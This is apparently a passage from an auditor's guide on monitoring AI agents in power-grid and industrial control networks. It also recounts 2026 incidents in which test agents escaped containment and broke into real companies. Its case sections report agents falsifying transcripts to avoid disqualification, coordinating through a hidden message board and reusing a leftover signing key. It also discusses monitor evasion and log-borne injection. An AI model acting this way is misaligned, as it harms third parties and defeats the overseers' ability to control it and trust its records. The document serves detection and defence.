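| A command outside the normal range or hour | An agent is exceeding its grant | Engineers run the annual battery test |
| Use of a decoy credential | An agent has collected credentials and tried one | A security scanner tests every key it finds |
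| A physical measurement that doesn't match the recorded commands | A command reached the equipment by an unrecorded route | The battery's protection system cut the power, or the meter is faulty |

A person misusing access could cause any of these events, so after an alarm, staff still have to trace the event to a program, as an auditor does with an unexplained command.

A rise in logins during an emergency is weak evidence of improper access. Nozomi Networks' *NERC CIP-015 in Practice #7* reports that read-only logins can rise by half during a storm as a utility's response centre fills with people. Time of day is a more useful signal for people's accounts than for service accounts, because software runs at any hour. If an engineer's account sends several commands a second at 3 am, a program is probably using it.

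An alarm triggered by any traffic works only on a network path that normally carries none. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). Before using such an alarm on a shared segment, the operator has to separate the equipment or list which devices may communicate.

Control networks should rarely need to contact a model provider, since language models usually run on the office side. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for a healthcare technology company that gives each type of agent a list of permitted destinations, then blocks and logs all other connections. A power station could do the same for its control network and leave model providers off the list. The list needs regular updates because a permitted service's network addresses can change, making legitimate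 connections look unknown. Like firewall logs, this check misses models that run locally.

A change in the type of command an account sends is often more informative than an unusual value. Some monitoring tools can read industrial protocols closely enough to tell a request for data from a command that changes something. If an account that has only read battery levels sends a new setpoint, staff should investigate even if the setpoint is ordinary.

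### Decoy credentials and physical measurements

A decoy credential is a key or password that looks real but grants no access, and that no person or program has any reason to use. The operator leaves it where an agent might find it, such as in a configuration file, and sets an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. If the maintenance token in the battery example had been a decoy, the agent's attempt to raise the charging cap with it would have set off the alarm.

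False alarms should be rare because decoys have no legitimate use, and the operator can set its own scanners to ignore them. However, a decoy can't catch an agent that misuses its own account, and it is much less likely to catch one that has plenty of real keys to choose from. At Maiti's company, one agent's start-up file contained 12 real keys. An operator should remove such credentials before relying on decoys.

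Real emergency accounts can work in a similar way. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises in *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* that any attempt to use a "break-glass" account should trigger the highest level of alarm. Staff will sometimes set off this alarm during an emergency, but they can quickly confirm that they did.

Physical measurements can reveal a change that left no trace on the network. If the log shows a command to charge a battery at 10 megawatts but the meter reads 18, something is wrong with the log, the battery or the meter. Comparing the log and the meter continuously can catch brief changes that would disappear in a daily total. The meter should report through a separate connection, because a faulty or compromised site controller could send the same wrong figure to both the operator and the monitoring software.

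### Why control networks suit baselines

Monitoring software compares network activity with a baseline, which is a description of normal activity. Baselines work better on control networks than on office networks because control networks are more repetitive. A controller may take the same readings from the same meters every few seconds for years, while office staff visit new websites and install new programs all the time. This is why NCSC considers anomaly detection especially useful in OT.

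Normal activity changes during software upgrades, tests of protection equipment and switches to a backup control centre, and these changes can look suspicious. Nozomi Networks advises against adding rare events to the baseline, because each exception also makes malicious activity easier to miss. Staff should instead describe the event the first time it happens, so they can recognise it when it recurs, and match each alarm to a ticket for approved work.

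Operators often mute alarms during maintenance. Attackers could use maintenance as cover, so NCSC recommends verifying that it is genuine. An auditor should also check that no AI agent can create or approve maintenance tickets that mute alarms about its own activity.

### What CIP-015 requires

CIP-015 is the North American standard for monitoring inside the perimeter of important grid systems. The first version, NERC's *CIP-015-1*, requires utilities to:

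- collect network data from places chosen according to risk, detect anomalous activity in it, and evaluate what they find
- keep the data about anomalous activity at least until they have finished dealing with it
- protect the monitoring data from unauthorised deletion or changes

FERC approved this version in June 2025 and ordered NERC to extend it to systems outside the perimeter that control access, such as firewalls and door-access servers. FERC approved the wider version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives the deadlines.

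| Date | What utilities must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | High-impact systems, and medium-impact systems with outside network connections, at control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | The access-control systems associated with those control centres |
| 1 October 2030 | Other medium-impact systems with outside connections, such as those at substations |
| 1 October 2031 | The access-control systems associated with these other sites |

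The standard leaves utilities a lot of choice. FERC had asked for rules that addressed the need for baselines, but NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024) explains that the drafters chose not to require them. Utilities also don't have to block anything. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025) says that most such monitoring is passive, and that many products avoid intervening so they don't disrupt equipment. The standard doesn't cover low-impact systems, serial links, or the simple electrical circuits that carry many sensor readings.

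A utility could therefore comply and still miss an AI system's access. In NERC's worked example, a utility doesn't collect traffic from a switch that connects operators' workstations, partly because the workstations don't normally communicate with each other. No traffic should pass between them, but the example relies instead on the workstations' own firewalls to log unauthorised connections. An auditor would need to check that the firewalls do this.

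An agent that sends ordinary-looking commands over its usual route may not appear anomalous, even if it has no permission to send them. Utilities can discard traffic they consider normal, so an auditor who later questions that judgement may have no data to check.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 450 operations a day, the figure Microsoft reported for its network agents. That makes 164,250 a year. Suppose also that five of these are unauthorised, and that a detector catches 95% of unauthorised operations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

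real alarms = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 a year

false alarms = 164,245 × 0.01 = about 1,640 a year

Only about one alarm in 350 is real. Staff would get four or five alarms a day, and a real one about every 11 weeks. If each alarm took 20 minutes to check, they would spend about 550 hours a year on false ones. After dismissing hundreds in a row, they might well dismiss the real one too.

A detector that caught all five unauthorised operations would barely change these odds. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps far more.

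| Legitimate operations wrongly flagged | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,640 | 1 in 350 |
| 0.1% | About 164 | 1 in 36 |
| 0.01% | About 16 | More than 1 in 5 |

One way to reach a 0.01% false-alarm rate is to raise an alarm only when two detectors flag the same operation. If each wrongly flags 1% of legitimate operations, and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of those operations. They would still catch about 90% of unauthorised operations if their misses were independent too. In practice, a storm can set off several detectors at once, so the real false-alarm rate would be higher.

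Trade associations told FERC that extending CIP-015 beyond the perimeter could increase false positives and cause "alert fatigue". According to NERC, one known limitation of monitoring systems is that they have high false-alarm rates until operators tune them.

### Exact rules before anomaly scores

When an operator can write down what is allowed, an exact rule is usually better than an anomaly score. An exact rule tests something that is either true or false, such as whether a command has a valid grant or whether anyone has used a decoy credential. An anomaly score estimates how unusual an event is, so the operator has to choose a cut-off, and some innocent events will always exceed it.

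Exact rules also produce false alarms when someone writes them badly. Microsoft's access system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be about 490 a year at this volume. But an engineer who finds a faulty rule can correct it and prevent the same mistake. Anomaly scores are harder to correct because changing the cut-off affects every other event.

Blocking a command that nobody needs is better still. NCSC warns that anomaly detection must not replace controls that disable unused commands, services and ports. If the battery agent never needs to discharge the battery, the gateway should refuse discharge commands instead of scoring how unusual they are.

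Anomaly scores are still useful for events that no rule covers. For example, an agent might stay within its granted access but start reading data from 40 sites instead of one. A sensible approach is to use exact rules for urgent alarms and have staff review the highest anomaly scores each day.

### How quickly operators notice

Agents can act much faster than people review logs. The logging standard CIP-007 requires utilities to review a summary or sample of the logs from high-impact systems at least every 15 days. An agent carrying out 450 operations a day would complete 6,750 in that time. In an isolated laboratory, AI models moved equipment on an unfamiliar control network within minutes.

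A survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals by the SANS Institute (2025), a security training organisation, gives a rough idea of how long detection takes in OT. Respondents' organisations detected nearly half of their incidents within 24 hours and contained 55% within 48 hours, but almost one in five took more than a month to fully fix.

The situation appears to have worsened since then. A third of organisations in the 2026 survey reported an incident, up from 21.5% the year before, according to *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026). *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that detection has also slowed.

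These figures cover security incidents in general, so they don't show how quickly anyone would notice an AI agent exceeding the access it was granted. They are also probably too optimistic, because the survey leaves out intrusions that nobody has noticed.

Many organisations would miss intrusions because they monitor too little. In the 2025 SANS survey, as summarised by Dragos (2025), 49% of respondents had detection designed for OT, and only 10% reported full visibility at Level 2, where operators monitor and control a process. Dragos also found adequate network monitoring at only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed itself. Dragos sells monitoring products, and the sites it assesses may not be typical.

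### Cutting an agent off

If an agent can do serious damage within minutes, software has to stop it, because people will usually be too slow. The least disruptive option is for the gateway to refuse only the forbidden command. Software can also cancel the agent's token, close its network connection or, in the worst case, disconnect the whole site.

NCSC notes that on a well-divided network, an operator can revoke one supplier's access and leave the others connected. If the network has no internal divisions, the operator may have to cut every external connection. A one-way hardware link can keep sending readings out during the isolation, so staff can still see what the equipment is doing.

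Cutting off an agent can cause an accident if equipment depends on the agent. Suppose the agent's token is cancelled while it is discharging a battery at 20 megawatts during the evening peak. If the site controller keeps following the last setpoint, the battery may run until it is empty. If the controller drops the output to zero, the grid immediately loses 20 megawatts. With the fleet of 60,000 home batteries, the sudden loss could be 300 megawatts. Engineers therefore need to choose a safe fallback in advance, such as reducing the output over several minutes.

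False alarms make automatic cut-off riskier. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of operations would disconnect the agent in this example four or five times a day. Automatic cut-off should therefore normally depend on exact rules, unless losing the agent does no harm. Even an exact rule can be dangerous if it acts everywhere at once. In Facebook's 2021 outage, a maintenance command disconnected the data centres. The DNS servers then all followed the same automatic rule and withdrew their routes, which made the outage worse.

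Staff may not be able to run a plant by hand for long. Only 15% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey said they could do so for more than 48 hours, Zorz reports. NCSC recommends testing isolation plans regularly and identifying which data flows must stay connected to avoid unsafe conditions. These tests should include the AI systems. An auditor can ask the operator to cancel an AI agent's token during an exercise, then check how long the agent takes to stop and what the equipment does next.

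### AI systems as monitors

Some operators use AI for monitoring. Some anomaly-detection products already use machine learning to reduce the number of alarms, and a language-model agent can read logs and settings that staff don't have time to read. At the healthcare technology company, an AI agent audits nine other agents. Maiti reports that the auditing agent made four high-severity findings in 90 days, all involving exposed credentials. These findings show that such a monitor can find real problems, but not how many it misses.

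The audit agent needs broad access for this work. Its list of permitted destinations includes every machine in the fleet, so anyone who took control of it could reach more than they could through most of the agents it checks. The operator should list the audit agent in the AI inventory, and the auditor should work out its effective permissions as for any other agent.

A monitor should be able to read widely but not change anything. The NCSC says monitoring and analytics systems should not have direct control over OT equipment. On an industrial site, the operator could send the monitor a copy of the logs over a one-way link. If the monitor recommends cutting off an agent, a separate gateway can check the recommendation against fixed rules, or a person can decide.

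A monitor with read-only access can still be misled by the data it reads. Outsiders can influence some of that data, since a failed login may leave a username of their choosing in the log. A language model may treat text in a log as an instruction, and Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that manipulated monitoring data can steer AI agents that run IT systems. A misled monitor might ignore a real alarm or recommend cutting off a healthy system. CIP-015's requirement to protect monitoring data wouldn't prevent this, because the misleading text is already in the data when the software collects it.

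Shah and Kathrotia recommend checks that need no model wherever possible. If a model is necessary, it can extract facts such as the account and the command, and a fixed rule can then make the decision. The model could still extract the wrong facts, so the operator should save its input and output for an auditor to review. The operator can also test the monitor by adding misleading entries to a copy of the logs and checking whether it still reports a known violation.

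## How known cases of unauthorised access came to light

In July 2026, an AI monitor helped detect other AI agents inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This was one of several documented cases this year in which AI systems left a test and entered a real company's computers. There is also evidence of people using AI to attack infrastructure, and laboratories have tested how well AI could do so. Only the first of these three kinds of evidence involves an AI system acting outside what its own developer allowed.

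### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents weren't supposed to have free access to the internet, but some got out of the test environment and searched for material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

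Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the pattern across several alerts revealed the intrusion (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused this work because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not know whose it was.

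OpenAI didn't know either, although it had received several warnings. Its agents had been using a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages.

| Date | Warning at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
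| 5 July | An alert led staff to an administrator-level break-in at the package store | Staff took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from the store's accounts | Staff stopped the test and traced the activity |

On 20 July, almost eight weeks after the first sighting, OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Even the last alert concerned a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had in effect compared their records, which identified the intruder when Hugging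 Face could not do so from its own records alone.

The agents' own records were less reliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR assessed contained falsified entries, which showed a different command from the one that ran. The agents' reasoning shows that they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but it arose on its own, whereas Dai and colleagues had to plant this weakness in their experiments.

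### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents within about a day. Anthropic added a fourth in its September assessment. In each case, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

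| Model | What it reached | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's live systems, including several hundred rows of data | Carried on after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, then a security company's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Stopped after recognising that the target was real |
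| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The malicious package was available for about an hour on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, before PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. Nobody connected it to an AI test at the time. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything, though the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but wasn't found until August, when Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR and came across a set that its first search had missed.

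Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports that a model reached a power grid, a telephone network or a bank's payment system. The closest case involving payments was Mythos 5's failed attempt to buy a phone number using credentials for online payment processors. PyPI is a kind of shared infrastructure, since companies everywhere install software from it. Anthropic hasn't named the affected companies, so outsiders can't check what services they provide.

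Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. This is reassuring about those runs but is weaker evidence about Claude in general, because Anthropic found the cases by searching transcripts, which is less likely to reveal cases where a model hid its actions.

The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Because the two searches found the same incidents, the two-list formula for estimating missed systems gives a total of four. But both searches relied on transcripts and on AI to read them, so they probably missed some of the same incidents, and the estimate may be too low.

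The incidents also show that a record of where a model connected is more useful to an auditor than the model's own explanation of what it was doing. In July, Anthropic accepted that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5's stated reasoning would also have led one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads the model's reasoning, to wrongly find that no real harm was occurring. Monitors that check and block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

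### How much depends on the developer

The public probably knows about Anthropic's four incidents only because the company searched for them and published what it found. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many of these may be much milder than a break-in. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst.

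Outsiders have uncovered some cases. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model exceeded its permissions but did not break out of containment.

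In September, researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but had used the wiki to swap answers to their tasks (Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026)). OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to set standards for when and how it shares such incidents. The researchers could find this incident only because the agents wrote on public pages.

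Even an independent investigation depends on the company's cooperation. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI set the dates the team could examine and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI took out nothing important to METR's conclusions. The team didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, and a small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from its data. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting, it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. That worry is reasonable, but it is also a good argument for making such investigations compulsory after serious incidents.

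### People using AI against infrastructure

On 19 August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts to target a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, advisory AA26-231A). The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and could read from and write to a controller. The most targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals and food.

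The U.S. agencies that warned of attacks on Siemens S7 PLCs say the attackers used AI, but don't explain how they know. They also don't name the victims, say how long the attackers had access, or identify the record that revealed the activity. Most of the activity was reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. Siemens said the advisory described no new flaws in its controllers, only new ways to exploit poor configuration (Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*).

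A separate campaign did more damage, but there is less evidence that the attackers used AI. Since at least March, attackers linked to Iran have disrupted controllers at US water, energy and government sites. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury learned of this by working with the victims, according to their advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A July update adds that the attackers had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without its operators knowing. The advisory's account of the attackers' methods doesn't mention AI.

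In August, news emerged of attacks on water systems in several US states. In some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. People have tended to merge these attacks with the activity in the Siemens warning, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* calls a link "likely". A link is plausible because both involved the same type of controller, but that doesn't establish that anyone used AI to change the water pressure.

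There is even less evidence about a British power plant that reportedly shut down for four days after a break-in by Iran-backed hackers. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, notes that the type of plant and the devices involved were unknown. The wider power supply was unaffected. Experts told Sabin that AI mostly reduces the time and expertise attackers need, and hasn't fundamentally changed how they break in.

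The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, is the broadest warning. It draws on victims' reports and the FBI's own investigations to describe AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The signs of an AI agent include very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found credentials. Some attackers used ARTEX, an AI tool for testing security, which can leave its name in the victim's logs. The name is useful but inconclusive evidence, because attackers can change the name their software leaves.

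The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some on infrastructure organisations. However, an attack on a power company may reach only its office network, and the FBI describes intrusions that end in stolen data rather than control of equipment. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

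| Case | Is the use of AI established? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers | Yes, the agencies state it | Mostly reconnaissance and testing |
| Attacks on controllers since March | No | Disrupted equipment, disabled alarms, financial losses |
| August attacks on US water systems | No, only a likely link to the AI-written scripts | Changed water pressure in some towns |
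| British power plant | No | Reported four-day shutdown |
| Campaigns since October | Yes, the FBI states it | Intrusions and data theft |

Among these cases, the evidence of AI use is strongest for those with the smallest reported physical effects. That could change quickly, because the agencies think the people behind the Siemens scripts are preparing to cause disruption.

### What the laboratory tests measure

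The consulting firm Booz Allen ran the isolated laboratory test in which AI models moved equipment on an unfamiliar control network. The models met every objective in all eight scenarios. In one case, Townsend reports, they got from a compromised outer perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes, far less time than most operators take to notice an intrusion.

The success rate was eight out of eight, but the sample is small. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 69% (0.69^8 is about 0.05). The 16 minutes also excludes the time needed to breach the perimeter, which could be the hardest part at a well-defended site.

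The security company Frenos tested only planning. Its researchers gave 10 AI models information about an industrial target and asked for the steps needed to reach a goal. Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9% (Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The best US open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded 5.2% of the time, and the best foreign one 36.2%.

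The differences are too large to be explained by chance. The test included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, or 252 per model if Frenos divided them evenly, which would put the margin of error on a 90% score at about four percentage points. The scores are harder to interpret, because a low score could come from a model that can't plan an attack or from one that refuses to, and a plan that looks right may fail on real equipment. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test on them.

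Both firms sell security services and benefit when operators are worried. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the tests, but not to dismiss them, especially since the results are consistent with what OpenAI's agents did to a real company. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, also reports a test in which Claude could help plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

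The tests show that a model with the right software can use a network path effectively once it has one, so auditors have reason to check paths and credentials more carefully. The tests do not establish whether any working site has such a path.

### Which records worked and which were missing

The most useful records came from outside the agent's team. Hugging Face's alerts revealed the intrusion, and its list of stolen credentials helped to identify the intruder. Transcripts also revealed incidents, but only after someone decided to read them. By then, Anthropic had held the evidence of its January incident for about seven months.

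Both companies also lacked a working check on the boundary of the test. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the open connection sooner by checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran. Its tests were meant to have no internet access, so a simple alarm on any outside connection would have been enough. Monitoring was harder for OpenAI because it allowed some of its agents limited access to the web or to software packages. Its monitoring did raise alarms, but people did not respond to them properly on 27 June.

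Hugging Face had no record of who owned the agents. A power company that found strange commands in its gateway's log would have the same problem. It might be able to tell that a program had sent them, but it couldn't tell whose program it was unless an AI developer searched its own records for a match.

Logs at industrial sites may also not go back far enough. In April, the agencies published internet addresses that the Iranian-linked attackers had used since January 2025, so that operators could look for them in old logs. An operator that keeps logs for only 90 days, the minimum for the most important North American grid systems, would already have lost the first year of evidence. Malicious control code can remain long after the logs are gone. In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, attackers replaced the programs on at least 75 devices, and that code was still turning up in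 2026. To find it, an operator has to compare the program on each controller with a trusted copy. The operator's screens may not help, because attackers in this year's campaign altered the data on them.

### Cases nobody has found yet

Developers and victims have probably missed other cases like these. It is known whether three of the affected organisations noticed the access, and only Hugging Face did. Hugging Face is a technology company that uses AI to sort its alerts, and many industrial operators monitor far less. Three organisations are too few to calculate a detection rate from.

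The unknown cases probably differ from the known ones. AI developers keep transcripts of their tests and now have a reason to search them, so test incidents at large companies are the easiest kind to find. Nobody has announced a comparable search for incidents involving agents that customers run on their own machines with open-weight models, and transcripts of those agents may not exist. An agent that misuses access its operator gave it would be even harder to find.

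In the known cases, the agents were trying to pass a test, acted conspicuously, and mostly stopped when their runs ended. This gives little support to the idea of an AI secretly keeping access to infrastructure for months. However, access can outlast the agent that obtained it, which should worry auditors. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. After any incident, the operator therefore has to look for leftover keys and accounts as well as stop the agent.

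*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI recommends automatic containment of AI-driven attacks. This makes sense where an exact rule triggers containment, but could be disruptive where most alarms are false. Containment also does nothing about access that began before the alarm existed. To look for such access, an operator can ask each of its AI suppliers how long they keep transcripts, whether they have searched them for connections that shouldn't exist, and how soon they would report a match.

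## Judging a claim that an AI secretly controls infrastructure

Covert control means a lasting ability to command infrastructure without its operator's knowledge. Nobody has publicly documented an AI system with this ability, but the idea that one exists spread widely in November 2026, when outages hit email, flights, banks and a US spy agency within a week.

### The claims in circulation

| Claim as people make it | What an auditor could check |
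|---|---|
| An AI already runs the grid, or a bank, and nobody has noticed | Whether equipment at named sites carried out commands that no known person or program sent |
| An AI caused that outage | Which change came just before the failure, and whose account made it |
| A chatbot admitted it | Whether that chatbot had the tools, credentials and network path to reach the equipment |

The claim about an outage is the easiest to check because it specifies a company and a time. A claim about "the grid" includes no site or date, so if an audit of one utility finds nothing, a believer can still say the AI is at another.

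### Why a chatbot's statement about itself is not evidence

A language model produces text that fits its training data and the conversation so far. The training data includes much fiction about AI seizing power, so leading questions can easily produce a confession in the same style. The same model may run with no tools in one place and with access to a battery's charging controls in another. It contains no list of the accounts and connections a company has given it, so it has information about its access only if the surrounding software supplies it.

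Models have both overestimated and underestimated their access. Microsoft's network agents requested tools they didn't have, while Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation as it broke into real systems. A chatbot's statement that it has no access to the power grid is therefore no better as evidence than a statement that it does.

Logs of the chatbot's tool calls and network connections would be evidence, especially if a separate system recorded them. A chatbot's statement can also be a lead if it includes a detail that isn't public. Suppose it gives the exact second a battery site received a command, and the site controller's log confirms the time. That would suggest data from the site had reached the chatbot, perhaps because a user had pasted it in. To show control, an auditor would have to trace the command to the chatbot's account. Nobody should ask a chatbot to prove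 its access by changing something on live equipment.

An operator should take statements by its own agents more seriously. If a battery agent reports that it used a maintenance token, it may really have found one, and staff can check the token's log in minutes.

### The case for taking covert control seriously

The best argument for concern is this year's test breakouts, in which AI agents entered systems without authorisation, falsified records and gained access that outlasted the agents themselves. None of the breakouts gave an agent lasting control of a power grid or a bank.

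Many industrial operators would also be slow to notice such access, and an agent with a legitimate account wouldn't need to break in.

Some people reasonably add that an AI capable of taking control could also hide it, so finding no signs of control shouldn't lower the probability of the claim much. But it can't raise the probability either, because we would also expect to find no signs if no AI were in control.

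### What lasting control would need

An AI would first need credentials that keep working. Operators replace passwords, tokens expire, and each login normally leaves an entry on a server the AI doesn't run. These would be serious obstacles at a well-run bank but small ones at a waterworks where staff share a password that nobody has changed for years.

The AI would also need a path into the control network that stayed open for months. A forgotten supplier connection could provide one, but a one-way hardware link would not. The AI could do without this path by leaving malicious code on a controller, but that code would only follow its instructions and couldn't respond to new events as an AI agent could.

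An AI model has to run on physical hardware. If a model had a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, it would need about 2,000 gigabytes of memory to load, which would fill 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Somebody has to pay for those machines and their electricity. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can search its records of each call to the model. A small open-weight model could run unnoticed on an office computer, so the need for computing power doesn't rule out covert control, but small models are generally less capable.

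Finally, an auditor can look for the effects of any control an AI has used. If a hidden command cut a power station's output, meters belonging to several companies would register the change. If it moved money between banks, the sending bank's records would have to match those of the receiving bank and the settlement system. An AI that never acted would leave no mismatch between records, and neither would one that skewed a forecast, because the operator's own software would then issue the commands. An auditor can test for skewed forecasts by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

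These requirements are much harder to meet across a whole country than at one site. Suppose an AI controlling a site has only a 2% chance per month of being detected there. It would then have about a 78% chance of controlling one site for a year without detection (0.98^12). With 100 sites, its chance of avoiding detection would be about 13% for one month (0.98^100) and practically zero for a year.

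This calculation assumes that each site has an independent chance of detecting the AI. If one fleet controller or cloud account reaches all 100 sites, the AI only has to avoid detection in one place. Secret control of a poorly monitored waterworks is therefore plausible, but it is very unlikely for a national grid run by hundreds of separate operators. An auditor worried about large-scale control should start with the shared systems.

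### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

The table draws on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (ABC News, 2026), and *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
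| 11 November (12 November in some reports) | Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and other services | A server upgrade failure, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer | Microsoft |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) network; flights grounded nationwide | A flood of data that overwhelmed older equipment | FAA |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase transactions | A software bug | JPMorgan Chase |
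| 16 November | United Airlines' pilot apps | A "technology issue" | United |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update | Apple |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app logins | A technical issue | Marriott |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance | NSA |

These causes come from the organisations whose systems failed, and none of them has published the logs behind its account. The explanations also vary in detail, from "a technology issue", which rules out almost nothing, to Microsoft's specific denial that AI or agents caused its outage.

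The grounding of flights has the most detailed public explanation. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that problems spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres at about 3:30 pm. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts were arriving every four to five seconds. The FAA's early findings pointed to radar equipment in Texas and a radio facility in Arkansas where its contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites, which is good evidence that the connection attempts came from one or both of them.

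The explanation changed several times. Unnamed sources first described a network update that caused a reboot and a crash, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed either the contractor or faulty equipment. On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by replacing a copper line with fibre. A day later, the FAA's head told Congress that the problems dated back to an attempted installation on 21 October, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

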